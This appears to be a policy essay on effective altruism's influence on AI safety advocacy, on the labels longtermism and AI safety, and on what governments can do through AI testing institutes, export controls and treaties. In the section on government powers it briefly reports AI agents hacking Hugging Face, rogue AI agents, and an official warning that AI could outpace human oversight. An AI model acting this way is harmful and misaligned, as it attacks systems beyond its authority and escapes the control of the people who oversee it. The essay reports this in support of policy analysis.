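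Politico had reported details that outsiders found alarming. In 2023 Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen fellows working on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. They came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the year before. The Senate's Democratic leader had chosen three senators as chief lieutenants on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, who was planning a licensing system for AI companies, had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI.

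Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Some AI researchers added that licensing would protect those companies from smaller rivals. Open Philanthropy replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden the companies that build them and spare everyone else. Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no policy goals and didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. An earlier description of the fellowship said it would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity.

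Fortune (2023) summarised the story as covert influence. That goes a bit far, since Politico found some of the placements on Horizon's own website. But Open Philanthropy wouldn't say how much it had spent on the fellows since its first grant of nearly $3 million. RAND had also received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. One of its researchers sent a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff and asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet, which RAND said was because the document wasn't final.

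None of this shows that the fellows changed a law. The senators' offices said the senators made their own decisions, and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* mostly repeats the same charge and defence. Bliss goes further and says the movement's advocates took a leading role in many recent efforts on AI and existential risk, advising national governments and international organisations. But he withholds details of most projects to protect his sources, so readers can't trace any particular decision to the advocates.

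The resistance that Ngo described is now much stronger. ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a White House memo attacked effective altruism as alarmist, globalist and sect-like, and Defense Department accounts posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". The Stanford Review accused the movement of orchestrating the campaign to slow AI down. Its evidence is mostly shared funders, past jobs and political donations, and in one case an account on the EA Forum. Such links are easy to find in a small field and don't prove that the movement planned the campaign.

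A later comment on Ngo's post argues that a humbler movement would not have avoided the backlash, because almost any prominent issue becomes partisan under the American electoral system. President Trump has called AI risk a hoax and regards the warnings as a threat to economic growth, so he would probably dislike them whoever gave them. Still, the movement's close ties to a few donors and companies make it an easy target. Ngo advises informing the public, guarding against concentrated power, and caring more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they already worry about AI. That seems sensible even if it wouldn't have prevented the backlash.

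Many of Bliss's interviewees preferred to keep their movement small. Research on social movements suggests that lawyers achieve more lasting change as part of a broad campaign, but these advocates feared that "going broad" would politicise the issue and weaken their careful reasoning. They worried that a campaign that stirred strong emotions would drift towards smaller, more immediate dangers.

By 2026 the leading advocacy groups in Washington had formed broad coalitions. *The Flood* (Leicht, 2026) describes a handful of AI safety organisations allied with labour unions, child safety groups and populists. Two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, had drafted a bill that would turn the strongest state laws on advanced AI into federal law and give more money to the government's AI testing centre. In return, it would override many state laws on AI development. Most of the allies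 would never have accepted that trade. Prominent safety groups rejected the draft, and one ran advertisements against Trahan that didn't mention the bill's safety provisions.

Leicht liked the draft but thinks it would have failed in any case. The larger worry is that nearly every group bet on waiting for a better deal. A politician who cares about AI safety but would accept a different compromise has few supporters to turn to and may fear being the next target. With more independent groups, some could have backed the bill while others fought it. The allies' other priorities also stood in the way of a deal on safety, which seems to confirm part of what Bliss's lawyers feared.

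### Is extinction the wrong question?

Some critics want this work to get less attention, whoever leads it. AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates the effects of automated systems, argues this in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Müller and Spielkamp). The organisation accepts that AI carries long-term risks but objects to how longtermists and effective altruists reason about them.

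Müller and Spielkamp say that people who discuss superintelligence treat its arrival as a fact to prepare for, when societies could decide what kinds of AI to build. They share the common objection to longtermist expected-value calculations, and add that these calculations make any harm to people alive today look trivial. They also think a focus on extinction seems neutral, because everyone opposes extinction, but favours utilitarian ethics over human rights. They say this focus also suits AI companies, which can fund research on distant dangers while avoiding responsibility for present ones.

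The objection to expected-value calculations is strong, but like Thorstad's, it doesn't affect the ordinary cost-benefit case. Events have weakened some of the other objections. In July 2026, 1,300 employees of leading American AI companies signed a letter asking the government to slow the development of automated AI. People who think a technology is inevitable don't usually ask for that. Müller and Spielkamp also wrote that longtermist ideas fitted well with the political activity of the current American administration, but the administration has since attacked those ideas. They call long-term and present concerns "structurally at odds" for as long as longtermists keep their methods, but the coalition of AI safety and child safety groups in Washington suggests that people with these different concerns can at least campaign together.

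Müller and Spielkamp's best argument should concern even people who care only about extinction. Human rights violations can erode democracy, and a weakened democracy may then be unable to cooperate with other countries or respond to a threat. This chain of events is hard to model, so researchers who prefer clear estimates may neglect it. The two admit they haven't shown how common this bias is, but their argument fits a wider complaint that the movement neglects ordinary institutions such as courts, parliaments, regulators and the civil service. Ngo observes that many people in AI safety expect the rest of the world to act too late, and people who believe that have little reason to invest in slow public bodies.

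The movement can point in reply to the Horizon fellowship, which trains people with technical knowledge and places them in government for a year or two, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* explains. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page from a charity that recommends donating to Horizon, says that every fellow who had finished by then had stayed in policy or public service. The fellowship does help the government, but a congressional office that borrows its AI expert from a donor still doesn't have the budget to hire one, and will need the donor again when the fellowship ends.

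### Leading by default and leading by right

In MacAskill's example, a lifeguard has a formal duty to save a child drowning in a pond. A passer-by who wades in has made no such promise and may simply be doing their best. But if the passer-by gets in the way of others who would have helped, they take on a duty close to the lifeguard's, which MacAskill calls "blocking-responsibility".

The movement led on AI by default. No government was working seriously on the danger, so the movement didn't need anyone's permission to study it, raise money or warn others. Leadership by default lasts only while nobody better placed is willing to do the job, and it can end for one task while continuing for another. For example, a regulator with the staff to set safety standards should take over that task, even if a non-profit still does better research.

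The movement would have a right to lead only if the people affected consented or if it could prove that its judgement is reliably better than theirs. Some of Bliss's interviewees came close to claiming better judgement. One said that following the values of people alive today might be "almost irresponsible", because they underrate unlikely disasters and overlook future generations. Another proposed calling the movement's accountability "internal", meaning that it rests on the integrity of its members' moral reasoning. Any group that thinks the public is mistaken could make the same claims. Most of the interviewees also wanted to be accountable to living people, and some denied that they could represent future generations at all.

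Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir and an ally of Trump, has compared AI safety advocates to a Leninist vanguard that claims special knowledge and restrains everyone else for their own good. The comparison is unfair to people who publish research and lobby openly, but it would reasonably describe a group that claimed a right to decide for humanity because it understood the risks best.

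The question is hardest when a government has the authority to act but calls the danger a hoax. The movement can still research, publish and campaign, as any citizens may, but the government's failure to act doesn't transfer its authority to a group of donors.

The more immediate danger is that a small movement can block other approaches, even without meaning to. A funder that provides most of a field's money decides which ideas go untried, and a few advocacy groups with a single strategy can scare politicians away from the alternatives. Zwetsloot, at least, has said he hopes government offices will one day have enough permanent experts to make programmes like Horizon's unnecessary.

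## Should the work separate from effective altruism and longtermism?

Many people now fear an AI disaster without having heard of longtermism. Since 2022 several members of the founding movement have argued that it should recruit by describing the danger and leave the philosophy for later. The evidence on recruiting is thin but mostly supports them. How far the organisations and the money should separate is less clear, and longtermists have some goals that other people don't share.

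### Starting from the danger

In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), the popular blogger Scott Alexander cited a forecast that gave a 10% chance of AI powerful enough to transform society by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If such an AI had the wrong goals, it could kill most readers under 50 and everyone they know. Yet effective altruists often introduced the subject by asking whether people in the year 30,000 matter as much as people today. Alexander thought philosophers should say what they believe, but that anyone else who introduced the subject this way would end up arguing about the wrong premise.

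Alexander also doubted that longtermism often changes the practical conclusion. To find a case where it does, he had to imagine a choice that real donors almost never face, between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and having a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the living, while a longtermist would much prefer the chance to prevent the war.

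Zabel (2023), in *EA and Longtermism*, made a fuller argument about recruitment. Claire Zabel led the Open Philanthropy team that funded the growth of the longtermist community, but this was her own view. Most of her colleagues had come to existential risk through effective altruism, often with longtermism as a second step. She asked what they would do if they woke up with no memory of that history and learned that the dangers were close. She thought they would probably tell people about the dangers and would find a detour through moral philosophy needlessly complicated. Progress in AI and Covid-19 had also made a direct appeal more believable than ten years earlier.

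Zabel was also uneasy, on grounds of honesty, about inviting people into a broad movement for doing good while expecting them to end up working on one particular problem. Still, she wanted only a medium-sized shift in recruiting for a few years. She acknowledged, as some evidence against her own view, that more of the people doing valuable work had come through effective altruism than she would have expected, even given how heavily the movement had recruited that way.

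*Effective altruism is no longer the right name for the movement* (2022), by an organiser of Microsoft's effective altruism chapter, proposes a separate movement for preventing extinction. The organiser thinks the combined movement loses both people who want to protect their own families and altruists who want to help the poor and find longtermism bizarre. During Microsoft's annual giving month, the chapter tells employees there is good evidence that some charities are orders of magnitude more effective than others. The organiser sometimes worries that some employees will later look up the movement, get the impression that it now focuses only on existential risks, and feel duped.

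### Does the case work without future people?

The cost-benefit case for government spending on existential risk doesn't depend on longtermism. But a donor can give to any cause, so a project has to beat the best alternative, not just pass a government's cost-benefit test. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (Lifland, 2022) makes this comparison with rough figures that count only people alive today.

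| Cause | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| AI safety | $375 |
| Animal welfare, converted into human lives | $450 |
| Preventing engineered pandemics | $1,000 |
| Preventing nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health, such as malaria nets | $4,500 |

The AI figure assumes that spending $100 million a year for 30 years would reduce the risk from 10% to 9.9%, saving 8 million lives on average for $3 billion. Lifland regards tenfold or even hundredfold differences as within the margin of error, so the table is no firm reason for someone who ignores future generations to prioritize preventing extinction.

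The figures for pandemics and nuclear war are even less reliable. Lifland started from an estimate that $250 billion would remove 1% of the risk from engineered pandemics, or about $104,000 per life saved, and then assumed that each dollar would achieve about 100 times as much. For nuclear war, he assumed only 10 times as much. If he had used the pandemic multiplier for both, preventing nuclear war would cost $125 per life saved and rank first in the table, although such a war would probably leave survivors. That would strengthen his argument, because someone who counts only people alive today may well prefer preventing a likelier disaster to preventing one that would come closer to killing everyone.

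Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, added in a comment to Lifland that the first billion dollars probably achieves 10 to 100 times as much as later money. Saving a life with later AI safety funding would then cost between $3,750 and $37,500, and malaria nets could easily be more cost-effective. Donors expect to give nearly $2 billion to AI safety in 2026 alone, so the field has passed that first billion.

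Alexander replied that normal people don't choose causes this way, and won't calculate when offered a choice between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages. His own view rests on a feeling that extinction would be worse than even many billions of deaths, a much weaker commitment than strong longtermism. Holden Karnofsky takes a similar position in the Cold Takes post *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*. He thinks the risks from AI are so large and neglected that they deserve attention on modest assumptions about how many people they affect, but he is less sure that very small risks would deserve it.

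Longtermism therefore matters much more to someone who wants to rank extinction above every other cause than to someone deciding whether to support a law.

Self-interest also has a limit as a motive, as a commenter on the Microsoft organiser's proposal showed with a calculation. Suppose AI poses a 10% risk, the whole field can cut that by a tenth, and one researcher does a ten-thousandth of the field's work. The researcher then has a one in a million chance of saving the world. An altruist would value that at thousands of lives, but a selfish person would be giving up a career to reduce their own risk of death by one in a million. This is the free-rider problem again. Fear is enough to make people vote for monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, since voting takes little effort, but somebody has to pay them to do the work, as employers do in every other field.

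### What shared values are good for

William MacAskill disagreed with Alexander, arguing that a movement should promote its goals and not just the means it currently favours. People who eat less meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken, so more animals suffer. Similarly, people who join only because AI might kill them may lose interest if progress slows. Others may decide that AI could cure ageing within their lifetimes and try to speed up its development despite the danger. This second worry is serious because a person who cares only about their own life has a reason to gamble on faster progress that someone protecting future generations doesn't have.

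A commenter on Zabel suggested that if effective altruists in the early 2010s had stopped explaining their principles and simply told people to give to the best charities, the movement might have taken much longer to notice the risks from AI. The example shows why somebody should keep comparing causes. But most people in a field don't need to, just as a vaccine researcher doesn't need to keep asking whether malaria matters more than cancer.

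Shared values also help strangers cooperate. Funders who trust a new organisation's aims can give it more freedom, and researchers who trust each other's aims can share unpublished work. An employer that hires for skill alone may train people who leave to build more powerful AI. But hiring people who share the movement's values is weak protection against this, since people worried about AI safety helped found several of the leading AI companies.

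*Regional EA groups should incubate more* (2026), by an organiser at EA Switzerland, proposes that a few "captains" who accept the philosophy choose the problems, and that a much larger number of skilled "rowers" work on them for a salary without having to hold any particular beliefs. This is a sensible way to hire, but it leaves the choice of direction with the same small group, which is what critics of the movement object to.

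### Which message works?

People argued about these labels for years with almost no data. *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (Rethink Priorities, 2024) reported three pilot surveys funded by donors on Manifund and by Open Philanthropy. Rethink Priorities, a research group, weighted the answers to match each country's adult population.

In one survey, about 1,400 Americans rated eight causes, each with a randomly assigned description that was either moderate or more controversial. The controversial wording generally lowered a cause's rating, but people liked pandemic prevention just as much when its description mentioned the possible "destruction of humanity".

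In another survey, Rethink Priorities divided about 2,100 Americans into three groups. One group rated names such as "existential risk reduction", one rated descriptions without the names, and one rated both together. Longtermism did badly in all three groups, and people chose it most often when asked for the least appealing item. Global catastrophic risk reduction was fairly popular in every group.

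In the third survey, about 1,200 British adults rated names and descriptions together on a scale from 1 to 7. AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. Rethink Priorities estimated that about 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism. Longtermism still scored above the midpoint of 4, so the average respondent mildly liked it.

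Rethink Priorities warns against relying on these results until larger studies replicate them. The second and third surveys used only one description of each idea. The one for longtermism referred abstractly to a future "hundreds or thousands of years away", while the one for catastrophes listed pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. A better description might have narrowed the gap, but some of it probably reflects a real difference in values. In other tests, which Rethink Priorities described in a discussion of *Older people may place less moral value on the far future*, 47–61% of respondents prioritized helping people now, while 18–34% preferred to treat future people as equals.

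The surveys also give a reason to distrust confident opinions about messaging. Prediction markets were wrong about four of the six results they covered, mostly because traders expected effective giving and effective altruism to beat AI safety and other work on catastrophes.

People who like a description of the work won't necessarily change careers to do it, and the only evidence on career changes is reports from organisers. A student organiser with experience of groups at Stanford, Harvard and MIT wrote in *AI Safety Field Building vs EA CB* (community building) that AI safety groups drew more engagement than effective altruism groups and appealed more to graduate students and professors. EA Switzerland also got better results from recruiting for AI safety and biosecurity than from teaching general principles, though its organiser calls this a "fuzzy data point".

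*Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (Todd, 2024) reports similar findings from more than 25 conversations around the end of February 2024, mostly with senior people in the field. Talking directly about AI safety was bringing in more people than talking about effective altruism, and some groups had already switched to it. Todd's contacts also reported a surge of junior recruits and suspected that the field now lacked people to train and manage them. A better recruiting message would do little to fix that shortage.

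### Three ways to organise the work

Until about 2022, most of the AI safety field was part of effective altruism. *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* (Barnes, 2023) contrasts this with global health and animal welfare, which existed before the movement and never depended on it. A commenter estimated that effective altruists gave $400 million to global health in 2021, less than 1% of the nearly $70 billion the world spent on development assistance for health that year. People in global health who tire of the movement therefore have many other places to work.

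If effective altruism and AI safety merged completely, they could share conferences, funders and an existing network of people who trust each other. But people who work on poverty would feel out of place, and some had told the same commenter that they already did. Another commenter on Barnes quotes MacAskill's fear that AI safety would "end up eating EA". MacAskill also described social pressure to hold particular beliefs, such as that the risk from AI is high. People in a merged movement would find it especially hard to admit that they had overestimated that risk.

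Barnes prefers two separate fields that still exchange people and ideas. The philosopher Michael Plant compared effective altruism in this arrangement to a university, where people learn about their options and then leave to do something. Nash (2022), in *Effective Altruism as Coordination & Field Incubation*, had also suggested that the movement connect people with organisations in whatever field suits them, instead of drawing them into its own. Separation could weaken effective altruism if all its best organisers left for AI safety. Gledhill (2023), in *Why EA Community building*, welcomed the new AI safety groups but argued that many organisers should stay, partly because the risks from AI might not turn out as expected.

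The movement could also stay small and specialise in starting neglected projects and handing them on. EA Switzerland's organiser describes a model in which a regional group spends up to $5,000 finding out whether a problem suits its region, then up to $30,000 on a small test of whether outsiders will give their own time. If they do, the group raises $100,000 to $250,000 to hire somebody. The project grows into an organisation with a few staff, acquires its own board and funding, and separates on an agreed date. None of the projects EA Switzerland has launched began with an outsider applying for money, but each time it advertised a job, more than 30 people applied.

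This arrangement seems the most promising, and it is compatible with separate fields. A small core can keep asking which problem to tackle next while each field recruits whoever is good at the work. Its weak point is the definition of independence, since EA Switzerland's organiser counts a project as independent even if all its money still comes from effective altruist funders, as long as it deals with them directly.

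Funding is the strongest remaining tie between AI safety and effective altruism. A group can quickly drop the effective altruist label, but Coefficient Giving alone expects to provide over half of the listed donors' funding in 2026. Todd thought in 2024 that $1 billion in a separate foundation might be worth several times as much as the same sum added to Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving has itself moved towards separation. In summer 2026 it supported some regional effective altruism groups on the condition that they didn't use the money for general community building.

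### What would be left for longtermists?

If governments, companies and voters took over preventing extinction for their own reasons, longtermists would still have work to do. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues against Maxipok, Bostrom's rule that anyone trying to help the world impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe.

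In the paper's main example, terrorists could soon build weapons that kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also make civilisation more authoritarian and less diverse, and so 5% less valuable, forever. Let P be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K the value of the future if we do, with the subscript b for doing nothing and x for acting. If a catastrophe is worth zero, the gain from acting is

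(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

If a good future is worth 100, the first term is 0.01 × 100, a gain of 1 from greater safety. The second term is 1 × (95 − 100), a loss of 5 from a worse future. The world government therefore does more harm than good, but someone following Maxipok would still choose it because the rule leaves out the second term.

The second term would hardly matter if almost every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. This might be true if every surviving society eventually came to hold good values. But a permanent dictator might never want to learn what is good. Different groups might also divide space among themselves, with some using their share well and others badly, so the value of the future as a whole could be anywhere between the two extremes.

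*Beyond Existential Risk* also has to show that people today can affect the distant future other than by preventing extinction. Its main answer is lock-in. An advanced AI could copy itself exactly and enforce a constitution indefinitely, and the paper considers some such lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, is less convinced, because the effects of most actions fade within years and new technology has often upset arrangements that looked permanent.

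The paper proposes that longtermists take on "grand challenges", meaning events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth. Its examples include the rights of digital beings, who owns resources in space, and which institutions are in charge when human-level AI arrives. Some of this work doesn't need longtermists either, because a dictatorship built on AI would oppress people who are alive today. Hutchinson observes that many people find that danger more plausible than extinction.

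The law of outer space is a better example of work that nobody else is likely to do, but longtermists don't seem eager to do it. MacAskill surveyed 16 people at a summit on existential security in February 2026 and reported the results in a comment to Hutchinson. Respondents ranked the concentration of human power through AI first among nine areas, misaligned AI second and space governance last. The sample was very small and self-selected.

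MacAskill's estimates show how far longtermists' priorities can differ from the public's. He thinks there is a less than 1% chance that something will happen by 2100 to stop life from Earth ever spreading to the stars, partly because an AI that took over from humanity would spread there itself. He therefore sees AI safety as a question of who guides the future rather than whether there is one. A parent who wants their children to survive would take little comfort from AIs settling the galaxy. Longtermists and the public can support the same AI safety law, but a public agency charged with keeping people alive might accept the strong world government, while a longtermist who believed the paper's numbers would have to oppose it.

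## What can governments do that others cannot?

Governments can tax, compel, keep secrets, take charge in an emergency and sign treaties. In 2026 the American and British governments began using several of these powers on AI. Britain has a well-funded institute that tests AI models but has no legal power over the companies that make them. The United States forced a company to withdraw its best models, on doubtful legal grounds, while the US government's testing centre had no permanent head.

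### Five powers at work

Governments can use tax revenue to pay for something before anyone knows whether it will work. In 2020 the United States committed more than $10 billion to Covid-19 vaccines and ordered hundreds of millions of doses before the trials had finished, so manufacturers could start production without worrying about finding buyers. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants are large for a private donor but far smaller than that commitment.

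A government's power to compel matters most with people who don't want help. American law requires every laboratory that keeps certain pathogens, such as the Ebola virus, to register, admit inspectors and let the FBI check its staff. Anyone who ignores the rules can go to prison. A foundation can offer a careless laboratory money for better equipment, but can't make it apply.

Some dangers are hard to study without secret information. An AI company can't easily test whether its model reveals nuclear weapons secrets, because most of its staff aren't allowed to know them. Anthropic therefore turned to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads and employs people who know these secrets.

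Governments also run the response when something goes wrong. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A month later, an AI-assisted cyberattack hobbled Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. By then, the British government had promised £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The unit could fill part of the gap in crisis coordination that Mengesha described, at least in Britain.

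Only states can bind one another by treaty. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, agreed to cuts and let each other's inspectors check them. States can also let a treaty lapse. New START, the last treaty limiting the US and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

### Assessing every danger together

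Most agencies monitor a single danger. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there’s a problem* says that no government has made a systematic effort to understand global catastrophic risk as a whole, and recommends the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 as a model.

Pielke (2024) notes in *Global Existential Risks* that both parties supported the Act. The assessment it ordered covers the next 30 years, much further ahead than most officials plan. The Department of Homeland Security commissioned the work from RAND (2024), which concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade.

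The Act also required officials to add a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe to the federal emergency plans, then test it in a national exercise. The government doesn't appear to have published either the strategy or the results of an exercise. The ten-year gap between reports is also too long to keep up with AI. RAND's assessment came out in October 2024, less than two years before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

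Britain has published a National Risk Register since 2008, based on a longer classified assessment. For each danger, officials describe a reasonable worst case and score its likelihood and impact. The 2017 edition put the worst case for a new infectious disease at several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 later killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. The same register had rated pandemic influenza as far more dangerous, and the official Covid-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

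The method suits floods and terrorist attacks better than existential risks. In the 2023 register, any event that kills more than 1,000 people gets the highest score for deaths, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people would get the same score for deaths as one that killed everybody. The register also covers at most the next five years. At Shulman and Thornley's rate of about 1.85% per decade, the risk of a catastrophe over five years is under 1%, which makes it easy to rank below more likely events such as a severe winter.

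The register at least helps ministers and the public hold officials accountable. After the inquiry's criticism, Britain held a large national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in late 2025. Such exercises can reveal which plans would fail, but fixing those plans requires funding.

### The British and American AI institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most powerful AI models before companies release them. Mint's *AI oversight* calls it the best-funded agency of its kind in the world, and reports that the government gave it £240 million in 2025 and that it spends about £66 million a year. The October 2026 budget added £120 million. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, some of whom had worked at leading AI companies.

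The institute also advises the prime minister, Andy Burnham. In July 2026 he put it under a new AI taskforce that reports directly to him, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee about a letter in which the institute wrote that it believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. It also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

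That conclusion is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the founding movement had been giving similar warnings for years. But it carries more weight from a public body that has tested the models itself. The prime minister acted on it by promising to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda, a response few private researchers could expect.

The institute's £66 million a year buys a lot of expertise, but the institute can't make a company hand over a model. Burnham has asked the AI companies to be transparent and has offered them the institute's help with evaluations. Most of the leading companies are American, so they could stop cooperating without breaking British law, and a harsh report would give them a reason to.

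The British institute's American counterpart is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the administration renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Redwood Research alone will get more than three times CAISSI's budget each year from Coefficient Giving.

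CAISSI has had problems besides its budget. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the administration hired and fired a director within days in April, that the next one resigned after a few months, and that an official who also has another job now runs it. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, reportedly because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

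Both countries have thus moved their testers closer to the head of government. This can bring money and attention, as it has in Britain, but it also makes it easier for politicians to suppress an awkward result. That worry is more serious in the United States because CAISI has been silent, so outsiders can't tell whether it is doing good work in private or very little work.

### A voluntary scheme with a threat behind it

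On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order published in the Federal Register. It told officials to create a secret set of tests for how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, America's signals intelligence service, would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Companies could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order stated that this part did not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

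The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out some weaknesses in the scheme. A company could refuse to take part, the tests might miss dangerous models, and the review might be too short to find the problems. The order also provided no new money. Since the threshold depends only on cyber abilities, the scheme might not cover a model that was dangerous because it could help design a pathogen.

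Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because officials feared that hostile users could get around the safeguards. The controls banned foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models, even inside the United States. In response, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and by 1 July both models were back (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

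No campaign group or donor could have forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Politico reported that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to do so voluntarily, so persuasion seems to have failed where a legal order worked at once. It is much less clear that the order made anyone safer. Bove writes that the models returned to much the same position as before. Anthropic did promise to let federal authorities test future models before release, assign research teams to the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of safeguard breaches. Those promises could be useful, but Anthropic might have made them without a shutdown.

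The order also changed how other companies behaved. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that once a government has punished a company for refusing its requests, a scheme is voluntary in name only. The centre is a think tank close to the Democrats, but the libertarian Cato Institute has made a similar complaint.

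The executive order said only that its own provisions didn't authorise licensing, and the Commerce Department was relying on export law, so the think tank isn't quite right when it also says that the June controls flatly contradicted the order. But export law may not cover these controls. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but a chatbot's future answers don't exist yet. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the department has said that potential access alone is not a release. Officials could in principle have listed the models themselves as controlled goods, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created the relevant category.

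The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and refused to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's testing institute, the best-funded in the world, could lose access to the models it most needs to test.

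### Inspectors, and a treaty without them

A government has no power beyond its border unless other governments agree to it. Such agreements can go as far as letting the International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN-linked body, check a country's nuclear material. The country declares what material it has and where. Inspectors then count and weigh the material, seal containers, install cameras and take samples to check that nobody has diverted any to a weapon. They aim to notice if 8 kilograms of plutonium goes missing, roughly what a country would need to make a first bomb.

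Iraq hid a weapons programme from International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors in the 1980s, so in 1997 the agency adopted a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to places a country hasn't declared. But inspectors still need the country's consent. North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. The inspections also don't limit the arsenals of the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers.

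The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Negotiators spent years drafting a system of checks, but the United States rejected it in 2001. In *The Precipice*, Ord noted that the convention's budget was smaller than that of an average McDonald's. The convention's permanent support unit of about four people organises meetings and collects the reports that countries choose to submit.

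More money wouldn't turn the unit into an inspectorate, because its members would have to agree to inspections. Biology is also harder to inspect than nuclear material, because bomb-grade uranium and plutonium are scarce and difficult to make, while a pathogen can be grown from a tiny sample in equipment that also makes vaccines. International bodies can still do useful work without inspections, such as running joint exercises, which require much less trust than letting foreigners into a laboratory. In 2017 the Global Priorities Project recommended such exercises for engineered pandemics, because most existing plans dealt with modest outbreaks in single countries.

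Companies train frontier AI models on huge numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could count these chips much as they count nuclear fuel rods. But a finished model is a computer file, and anyone who steals it can copy it. Inspections would therefore work best before and during training, and would be of little help once a model had leaked.

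Burnham has proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

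Of the guardrails, independent checking would make the most difference, but the release doesn't say who would choose the experts or what would happen to a company that refused them. Unless those questions are answered, the compact would resemble the Biological Weapons Convention more than the nuclear inspections. The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and these may supply some of the missing detail. The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait that long.

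### Elections, rivalry and capture

The G20 includes the United States and China, and neither is likely to slow AI development if it thinks the other won't. Trump has made winning the AI race a national priority. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Britain can write standards and persuade smaller countries to adopt them, but an agreement without the United States would leave out most of the companies it is meant to restrain.

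Policy also changes when the government changes. President Biden signed an order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Some of the tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble those he had cancelled, so the government lost more than 16 months of work on them.

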